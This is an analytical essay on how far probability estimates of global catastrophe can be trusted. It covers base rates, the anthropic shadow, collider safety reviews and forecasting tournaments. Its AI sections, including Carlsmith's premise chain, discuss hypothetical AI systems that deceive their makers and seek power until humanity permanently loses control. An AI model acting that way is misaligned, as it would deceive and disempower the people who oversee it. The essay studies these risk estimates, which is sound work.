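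He also estimated a broader outcome, the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would end up controlling. These estimates ran from 5% to 60%, much higher than his figures for extinction. Some of these outcomes would be existential catastrophes even if everyone survived, though others would not, because the AI might use the resources as people wish. So a low base rate for extinction doesn't imply an equally low one for existential catastrophe.

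### The record of failed prophecies

People who doubt the danger are often thinking of another reference class, predictions that the world is about to end. William Miller, an American preacher, persuaded thousands of followers that Christ would return in 1843 or 1844. The broadcaster Harold Camping announced Judgement Day for 21 May 2011. Scientists have made bad predictions too. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, though he was predicting famine, not extinction. If someone collects 100 prophecies of doom, all of them false, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of just under 1% of coming true.

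The difference between a forecast based on scripture and one based on computer science matters, but data and a mechanism don't guarantee a good forecast. Ehrlich had both and was still badly wrong. Predictions by scientists about new technology would be a more relevant comparison, but there would be few of them, and people would argue about every case. The comparison would also have to include warnings that people acted on, which can look like false alarms to someone who only checks whether the disaster happened. For example, chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases would damage the ozone layer, governments later restricted the gases, and the worst damage never came.

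Failed prophecies are mainly evidence about the people who make them. If prophets announce the end of the world whether or not it is in danger, we can ignore them, just as we can ignore the alarm of a reader who would have been frightened either way. But someone who thought there was a 5% chance of catastrophe on other grounds should still think so after learning that the latest prophet is unreliable.

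### Can quiet years bring people with different priors together?

In most of science, the choice of starting point matters less as time passes. A critic of p(doom) figures argued in 2026 that this won't happen with unprecedented catastrophes, however rational everyone is.

The argument begins with what the critic calls a canonical probability, one on which all reasonable scientific approaches converge as evidence comes in. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical even though nobody has seen one, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and each new observation bears directly on the answer. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. One person expects advanced systems to pursue goals of their own and deceive their makers, while another expects companies and governments to keep them under control. If both views fit everything that has happened so far equally well, the likelihood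 ratio is 1 and neither person has a reason to change their view.

Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone soon after it surpasses human abilities, and another thinks the chance is 1%. If twenty years pass without superhuman AI or a catastrophe, their estimates should not change, because neither expected a catastrophe before superhuman AI. Hubinger rates the risk from existing models as low, so he would expect an uneventful year with those models.

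Years without a catastrophe count against some other versions of the danger. If AI already had a 5% chance of killing everyone each year, the chance of surviving twenty years would be only about 36%. Someone who started out giving equal credence to that hypothesis and to there being no danger would, after those twenty years, lower their credence in the danger from 50% to about 26%. So whether a lack of disasters is reassuring depends on when the danger is supposed to begin.

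The critic adds that new evidence can increase disagreement. If an AI system finds thousands of security holes in common software, one person may see a dangerous ability to attack and another a powerful tool for defence. Their disagreement then grows and shrinks as evidence arrives, and may take a very long time to resolve.

If an existential catastrophe means that humanity *never* recovers, no finite stretch of history can confirm that one has happened, because recovery might still come later. Any practical rule for deciding which futures count as permanent loss will misclassify some of them. This is a serious problem for broad definitions of existential risk, but it hardly affects a forecast that every human will be dead within ten years.

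One reply uses the example of a planet that a meteor has never hit. Its inhabitants see a Moon-sized rock heading towards them. They would be foolish to call their chance of extinction unknowable just because no such impact had happened before, since they can work out the result from physics. The critic agrees about the meteor but thinks the AI case is different, because everyone on the planet accepts the same physics.

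A better reply is that there is far more evidence than the lack of a catastrophe. People who argue about AI risk make claims about how training works, how companies compete and how governments respond, and we can check many of these claims now. An ideal reasoner might find that some of the rival views fit the present better than others. The critic answers that even a lot of data doesn't help unless the rival views predict different things.

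I think the critic is right about catastrophe-free years taken alone, but the stronger conclusion follows only if the rival views agree about everything observable before the catastrophe. The critic mostly assumes that they do, and this is probably true of some pairs of views but not others. The critic also suggests that opponents should agree in advance on warning signs and on what each would mean, which only makes sense if some views make different predictions.

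### The anthropic shadow

This report has so far treated survival as ordinary evidence, but some researchers think it is misleading because nobody could have observed anything else. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this observation selection effect makes us underestimate the rate of the worst natural disasters, because no one is left to record the histories in which everyone died. They call these hidden histories the anthropic shadow.

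In their example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a period of a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Picture 2,000 planets like ours. On 1,000 of them there is no eruption and everyone lives. On the other 1,000 there is an eruption, and people survive on only 100. Survivors therefore live on 1,100 planets, and just 100 of those have had an eruption:

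P(eruption | survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

Here P is the chance of an eruption and Q is the chance of surviving it. Eruptions happen on half of all planets, but only one in eleven planets with survivors has had one, so the true chance is 5.5 times the frequency survivors see. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone.

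They see a possible trace of the effect in the record of impact craters. Their plot of known craters by size and age shows almost no large, recent ones. The clear exception is the crater from the impact 65 million years ago that many scientists blame for the end of the dinosaurs. If an asteroid 100 kilometres across had hit the Earth in the past million years, we wouldn't be here, so the lack of such a crater might be weak evidence about how common such asteroids are.

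The worry applies mainly to dangers whose frequency researchers estimate from records on Earth, such as impacts, giant eruptions, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. Evidence from beyond Earth can reduce it. Astronomers can look for asteroids directly. Craters on the Moon could also provide a record that doesn't depend on human survival, but nobody can yet date enough of them precisely.

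### Using the date of Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for a way around the problem. Some people feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, and physicists had replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom objected that the Earth's survival didn't show that these natural collisions were harmless, because we would find ourselves on a surviving planet however rare such planets were.

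For some scenarios, the other planets provide enough evidence. If collisions could turn a planet into a black hole, some of our neighbours might have become black holes without killing us, and none has. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, is harder to judge. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or study a region it had destroyed.

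Tegmark and Bostrom's solution was to use the time at which the Earth formed. Suppose vacuum decay destroys regions of space at random, on average once every τ years. A destroyed region can't form new planets, so if τ is short, almost all observers should live on planets that formed early. To calculate how early, they took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t after the Big Bang and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the chance that the region was still intact.

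The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such catastrophes struck on average more than once every 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed so late. If they struck more than once every 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% would. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike less than about once in a billion years. According to the report they relied on, natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in a collider, so the yearly risk from colliders is below 1 in a trillion.

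The method is clever because the date provides information beyond the fact that we survived. But it covers only catastrophes that happen independently of human activity. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war, engineered microbes and other disasters that become possible only after people develop a technology, so their result gives no reason to think the risk from AI is low.

### Thomas's case against the shadow

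Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks there was never much of a problem to solve. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), he argues that people should judge a hypothesis by the evidence they have, and that whether they could have had other evidence makes no difference in itself. Humanity's long survival is more probable if fatal disasters are rare, so it is evidence that they are rare.

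The effect Ćirković and his colleagues describe is real, but Thomas considers it only half of the calculation. In an example with the same volcano, humanity again has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption and has lived through 11 periods, only one of which had an eruption. We can compare a high chance of eruption, 1/2 per period, with a low one of 1/11, which matches the observed frequency.

- Surviving all 11 periods has a probability of about 0.14% if the chance is high and 39% if it is low. Survival favours the low chance by about 281 to 1.
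- Among histories in which people survive, exactly one eruption has a probability of about 39% if the chance is high and 10% if it is low. This favours the high chance by about 3.9 to 1.

Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives about 72 to 1 in favour of the low chance. The shadow argument uses only the second comparison, which Thomas calls a form of base-rate neglect. Directly comparing the probability of one eruption in 11 periods under each hypothesis also gives 72 to 1. The 10% chance of surviving that eruption is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels out.

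He supports this with a thought experiment about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars. Eruptions on Earth can't harm Jill, so she would still be alive if everyone on Earth had died. She studies Earth's history, finds few eruptions and no fatal ones, and concludes that eruptions are probably rare. Jack has the same historical facts and knows only one more thing, that he is Jack. It's hard to see why this should make eruptions more probable.

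Survivorship bias is a real mistake in other settings, which may be why the anthropic shadow seems convincing. Suppose a researcher finds ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, and none has died of a heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose them for having survived. If the researcher had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. Thomas argues that we can't just assume humanity is like the first group. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, also concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine, though it cautions that many clever people disagree.

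The weak point in Thomas's case is a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. A fatal eruption changes how many people ever live. Suppose someone knows the possible histories of the world but not which person they are. If one history contains 10 people and another contains 100, learning "I am Jacob" favours the smaller one by 10 to 1, because Jacob is a tenth of its population and only a hundredth of the other's. On some theories, learning who you are should therefore alter your estimate of any danger that affects the size of the population. Thomas thinks we should match our credences to known chances in ordinary situations and not worry about what someone so strangely ignorant would believe. I find this sensible, but not all philosophers who study these puzzles agree.

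### What holds on either view

The dispute barely changes the upper limit on the rate of natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the shadow by testing several models of how long a species needs before it can study its own past. When that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction raises their limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. This is because if extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that produced scientists before dying out would mostly have done so within about 1,000 years. Our much longer history is therefore evidence against such a high extinction rate.

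The limit fails only if scientists almost never appear early, for instance if every species needs a fixed 195,000 years to produce them. The three researchers consider this implausible, partly because some human groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks the limit needs no correction even in this case, because humanity's survival through a long wait is evidence of a low extinction rate. He makes the same point about vacuum decay. The rule of three, applied only to the 13.7 billion years that our region has lasted, gives a 95% limit of one catastrophe per 4.5 billion years, which is stricter than the limit of one per 2.5 billion years that Tegmark and Bostrom obtained from the Earth's formation.

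The anthropic shadow isn't evidence of danger. Even if Ćirković and his colleagues were completely right about an event that always kills everyone, survival would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it wouldn't change a person's credence that the risk is high. Any reason for a high credence would have to come from elsewhere.

For recent technologies the dispute matters even less, because the record is so short. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If we take that record at face value, as Thomas would, the 95% upper limit on the chance that they cause extinction is about 3.7% a year. A risk that high would make extinction more likely than not within twenty years, so the record rules out very little. For superhuman AI there is no record yet, so under either rule the initial estimate of the risk stays the same.

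## How far can a calculated probability of catastrophe be trusted?

When there are no past cases to count, people can calculate a probability from what they know about how the world works. Engineers did this for the reactor estimates that Weinberg distrusted, and physicists have done it for experiments that some people feared would destroy the Earth. The calculated probabilities are often tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that nobody should take such a probability at face value, because the people who calculated it may have made a mistake.

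Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with it unsound, and these cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives:

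P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not-A) P(not-A)

A safety report provides only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, making the total about a thousand times the reported figure. Refining the calculation to reduce P(X | A) to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to that total.

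Ord and colleagues use retraction rates to defend the one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw. Medical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. And many flawed papers are never retracted.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, just as a bridge usually stays up even if the engineer made a mistake in the calculations. This chance should be roughly the probability a person would give to catastrophe without the argument. If it were also one in a billion, the total would stay at one in a billion. So the formula can't correct a safety report by itself, but it identifies two further numbers that people need to defend before they rely on the report.

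### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be inadequate, the model may be inadequate even if the theory is fine, or someone may have miscalculated:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Here T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculation, respectively, are good enough. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers take a theory of gravity, build a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies they think matter, and calculate the asteroid's path. A theory can be good enough without being perfectly true. Newton's theory of gravity is wrong in some details, but it's accurate enough for most purposes.

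Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated from the planet's loss of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but its true age is more than a hundred times his upper figure. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which produces heat inside the Earth.

Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on 1 March 1954, is an example of a bad model. Its designers were expert physicists who knew how much was at stake. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb's fuel. Those reactions supplied much of the energy. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

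Risk analysts can also miscalculate. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives may depend on them. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to do better, but probably not thousands of times better, and suggest that about one in 1,000 simple calculations is wrong. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results.

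### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

Physicists first took a calculation of this kind seriously during the Second World War. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the atomic bomb, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He said that in 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group in Berkeley whether a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release heat, which might cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the idea "incredibly unlikely".

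The first test took place in July 1945. A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in a secret report at Los Alamos. A fire can spread through the air only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. Wherever the physics was uncertain they chose the more dangerous assumption, and they still found that the air would always lose energy faster than it gained it. At the worst temperature, around 100 billion degrees, it would lose energy only about 1.6 times as fast. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a far larger bomb than any then planned, and a further effect would then have drained away more energy.

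The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they never gave a probability.

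One famous estimate comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Nautilus repeats this figure, but Horgan gives one in three million. Kent could not see how anyone could have calculated either number. When he asked Bethe through a colleague, Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had already written in 1976 that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did state the figure, because he never corrected her.

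Bethe told Horgan that at the test he worried only that the bomb might fizzle. He was right about the atmosphere, but it is less clear that he was entitled to be so sure. Castle Bravo was two to four times as powerful as its designers predicted, a larger error than the margin of 1.6, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because that margin already included several pessimistic assumptions. The most reassuring evidence came from outside the original calculation. Weapons designers who tried to ignite deuterium, a much better fuel than air, found it very hard. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that even a 20-million-megaton bomb could not ignite the oceans unless they contained about twenty times as much deuterium as they do.

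### The heavy-ion collider

Similar fears returned in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for smashing gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in *Scientific American* that such collisions might in theory create a "strangelet", a lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A dangerous strangelet would convert any nucleus it touched into more strange matter, until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but the media took up the story anyway, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Wilczek then joined the committee that reviewed the danger.

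Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that the collider could cause a strange-matter catastrophe only if four conditions were all met. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to be dangerous, the collider would have to be able to make one, and the lump would need a negative charge so that it attracted nuclei. They thought each condition was unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, which cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have bombarded for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

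The Moon is an imperfect comparison for a collider because cosmic rays hit nuclei there that are standing still. Any strangelet would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up. In a collider the beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out slowly enough to survive. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Strangelets from these collisions would drift into star-forming gas and eventually destroy the stars that form from it, in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. From this rate, Dar and colleagues calculated that the collider had less than a 2-in-a-billion chance per year of making a dangerous strangelet, and concluded that it was safe to run for 500 million years.

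Kent objected that this misreads the limit. The limit allows a risk of almost 2 in a billion per year, which would give about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over 500 million years. Because it is only an upper limit, the true risk could also be zero. Over the experiment's planned ten years, the limit was 1 in 50 million. Multiplying that by the 6 billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called multiplying the limit by the population "absurd".

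The Brookhaven committee made a worse mistake in the first version of its review. It described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at the cause. On the committee's most cautious assumptions, if the collider was almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, so its survival would be practically impossible. But the number of strangelets falls in step with the risk:

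| Chance that the collider causes a disaster | Expected dangerous strangelets on the Moon so far | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 10,000 | e^(−10,000), practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but hardly any against a risk of 1 in 10,000. After Kent complained, the committee removed the reassuring phrase. It tightened its weakest limit to 1 in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths, and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. It relied instead on its theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Kent accepted that this might be defensible, but the laboratory had originally made a different argument to the public. For twelve years, Kent's own paper mistakenly gave one of the committee's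 limits as twice its real value.

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far more than the risk the argument was meant to establish. The committee acknowledged a gap that other people had found in the argument, which was that a strangelet might last long enough to do damage on Earth but still decay before it reached a star. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction for observation selection effects. Thomas would say that no correction was needed, but the original reviewers hadn't considered the matter.

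Other people need time to find such mistakes, and a near deadline gives them less. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent proposed that one group should make the case for safety while another tried to refute it. He later added that this should happen well before an experiment and involve experts who have no stake in it.

### Adding independent arguments

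An argument is more likely to fail the more steps it has, but additional arguments for the same conclusion can make that conclusion more secure. Physicists added arguments in this way for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. CERN's 2003 safety study relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. Nobody had ever observed this, so Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if the theory was wrong.

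They first argued that most such black holes would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would also make charged black holes, which would slow down and stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival is evidence that charged ones are harmless. To be dangerous, a black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating, although physicists explain both processes with similar quantum principles.

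Giddings and Mangano then supposed that this happened anyway. The collider could make black holes only if space had extra dimensions that strengthened gravity over short distances. If this extra strength faded out within about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to grow dangerous. If it extended beyond about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, which are dense old stars that can stop even very fast black holes, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Since the two ranges overlap, the Earth would be safe wherever the extra strength faded out.

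Ord and colleagues praised this structure, because each argument matters only if the previous ones fail. If three arguments each had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. But if there was also a 1-in-10,000 chance of a single error that ruined all three, the chance of all three failing would be about 1 in 10,000. Kent had made a similar point about the earlier collider, for which the calculations from astronomy relied on some of the same physics as the theoretical argument.

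Even so, Ord and colleagues didn't think the 2008 analysis settled the matter. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for a number that low. But even with a flaw in the safety case, disaster would require extra dimensions of the right kind, which Giddings and Mangano report most physicists consider somewhat unlikely. It would also require black holes that don't evaporate, which most consider close to impossible.

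Critics said that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can rule out a tiny chance that it would destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, which means the two expected losses cancel out. This answer is reasonable for pencils, but it depends heavily on what counts as a plausible mechanism. Strangelets had one, at least in theory, and people who disagree about the risk from AI often disagree about whether it has one.

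The paper also applies the formula to its own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and that people should accept reported figures as they stand. In the opening example, the probability would then be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

### When the argument is for danger

The formula works in the other direction as well. Suppose someone has an argument that, if sound, makes it 99% likely that AI will kill everyone by a certain date. She gives the argument an even chance of being sound, and thinks that if it isn't, the probability of extinction is 5%:

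P(X) = 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.495 + 0.025 = 0.52

Her probability of catastrophe drops from 99% to 52%, or from odds of 99 to 1 to about even. Someone who is almost sure of catastrophe because of a single argument needs to be very confident in that argument, and few arguments about a technology that doesn't exist yet deserve that much confidence.

But doubting the argument isn't enough to make her think that AI is safe. P(X) is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it always lies between them. If she gave the argument only a 10% chance of being sound, her estimate would still be about 14%, and if she rejected it completely, her estimate would be 5%. She has to base that 5% on something else, such as base rates or other arguments for danger. A critic who finds a flaw in a famous argument for doom therefore still has to assess how likely catastrophe is without it.

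The possibility of error matters most for extreme estimates. If she had started at 10% instead of 99%, the same doubts would have lowered her estimate only to 7.5%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to calculate a probability of AI catastrophe step by step is by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. This is a risk of existential catastrophe, which people might survive. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

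| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power is good for | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
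| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication doesn't require the premises to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith called his result of about 5% "highly-unstable", and he got results from about 1% to about 40% with other plausible inputs. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%.

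He doesn't seem to have published new figures for the separate steps, so readers can't tell which premise he changed his mind about. He may have come to treat the first two premises as certain, which would raise the product to 9.9% if the other four stayed the same. Or he may have had a general sense that 5% was too low, in which case his revised estimate depended little on the separate steps.

The 5% also covers only one route to disaster, as Carlsmith says. A terrorist might use AI to make a virus, for example, without any AI system seeking power. If there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by another route when this chain fails, the total rises from about 5% to about 7%.

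In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also break the path to catastrophe into steps and ask for separate evidence on each, but they refuse to give a probability because they think a single equation would hide the differences between an AI that escapes control, a person who misuses one, and companies that cut corners to compete. This avoids false precision, but it leaves a government with no number to compare when it has to choose between addressing AI and addressing other dangers.

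### Does multiplying many steps make the answer too low?

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, reviewed the report and put the same risk above 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he agreed that the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% but thought 5% was much too low. Part of the disagreement is about method. Yudkowsky calls it the "multiple stage fallacy" to divide an event into many stages, give each a modest-sounding probability and multiply them until the result is tiny. In an online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, one critic guessed that this fallacy was the main methodological reason for the gap between the estimates.

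People are reluctant to say they are 99% sure of anything, so each extra stage tends to lower the calculated probability. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* raises this objection to a more recent estimate with five stages. At 90% per stage the product is 59%, and at 80% it is about a third. Someone who divided the same event into ten stages at 90% each would get 35%.

It's also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. The fifth row of Carlsmith's table assumes that AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who answers with today's world in mind will probably give too low a figure. But that much damage might frighten governments into acting, which is a reason for a lower figure, so the direction of the error isn't obvious.

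In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump an overall chance of about 2%, yet he won. A single surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were clearly related, because a candidate who does well in the early contests becomes much more likely to do well later.

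*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a prize competition, provides some direct evidence about the size of the bias. It reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who estimated the chance that AI, once it matches human abilities, escapes control and causes a catastrophe. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while the product of their average answers to six separate steps was 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. So multiplying lowered the answer by about a fifth to a quarter. The sample was small, and people may have tried to make their answers consistent, but the effect is far too small to explain the difference between 5% and 77%.

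The essay's main claim is that the risk is probably much lower than these averages, with a best estimate of 1.6%. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The risk is 81% if both probabilities are high (a one-in-four chance), 9% if only one is high (one in two), and 1% if both are low (one in four). The risk is therefore probably 9% or less, but the average over all the cases is 25%, and someone who doesn't know which case is real should use that average when deciding what to do. The essay gives good reasons to find out which case is real, but weaker reasons to replace 18.7% with 1.6%.

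Soares's deeper objection is that Carlsmith divided up the wrong event. Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong for humanity to lose control, whereas Soares thinks a series of things must all go right for humanity to keep it. Yudkowsky's seven safeguards fit Soares's version, because each will probably hold but there is a 52% chance that at least one fails. Both ways of dividing the problem are valid, so a person can do the calculation each way and check that the chances of catastrophe and survival add up to 100%. If they don't, some of the inputs are wrong. This check is also useful for people who find Soares's version more natural, because their estimate of survival will fall with every requirement they add.

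### Are the inputs too high?

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also reviewed the report, thinks Carlsmith erred in the other direction. Thorstad's estimate was 0.00002%, or one in 5 million. In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he concentrates on the claim that advanced AI would seek power. He accepts that power would help a system achieve many different goals. But it doesn't follow that the system would pursue power, much less that it would continue until humanity had none left. He thinks Carlsmith argues well for the first claim but offers much too little support for the other two.

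This criticism is better than a general complaint about multiplication because it identifies the step that needs more evidence. In Carlsmith's chain, the final probability is proportional to each input. If the 65% for the fourth premise should be 0.65% and the other estimates stay the same, the total drops from about 5% to about 0.05%.

Thorstad's estimate is so low that it raises the problem Ord and colleagues began with. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his reasoning contains a serious flaw, in which case Carlsmith's original 5% is about right. The probability of catastrophe is then about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is 2,500 times his estimate. The same 1% doubt about Soares's reasoning would lower his 77% estimate by less than one percentage point. Lowering it to 41% would require a 50% chance of such a flaw.

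## What are expert forecasts of AI extinction worth?

Soares and Thorstad reviewed the same report by Carlsmith, yet Soares's estimate was almost four million times Thorstad's. One could get a less personal estimate by asking a large group of people, or by finding people whose past forecasts were right. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried both.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the institute brought 169 people together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. For several months they made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other.

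Nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that careful people who look for the truth will reach similar answers, so the best way to predict those answers is to look for the truth too. The organisers also offered money for persuading others.

The results for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 appear in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), a critical essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor:

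| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median forecast was eight times the superforecasters', and months of paid debate did little to narrow the gap. The organisers reported that few people changed their minds, "even among the most active participants".

A follow-up study brought together a sceptical group and a concerned group, whose estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI were 0.1% and 25% respectively (Lohn, 2026, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*). The concerned group put weight on the precedent of intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. More news about AI won't easily settle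 these disagreements over which past cases resemble AI and how often long arguments fail.

Reciprocal scoring may not have helped much here. It has produced good forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, but forecasters could find evidence about those. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when there is little evidence, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from a number everyone knows. The tournament's medians are now such numbers, so forecasters in a later tournament could agree more without having learned anything.

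### How accurate were the forecasters?

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three standard AI tests and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

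| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
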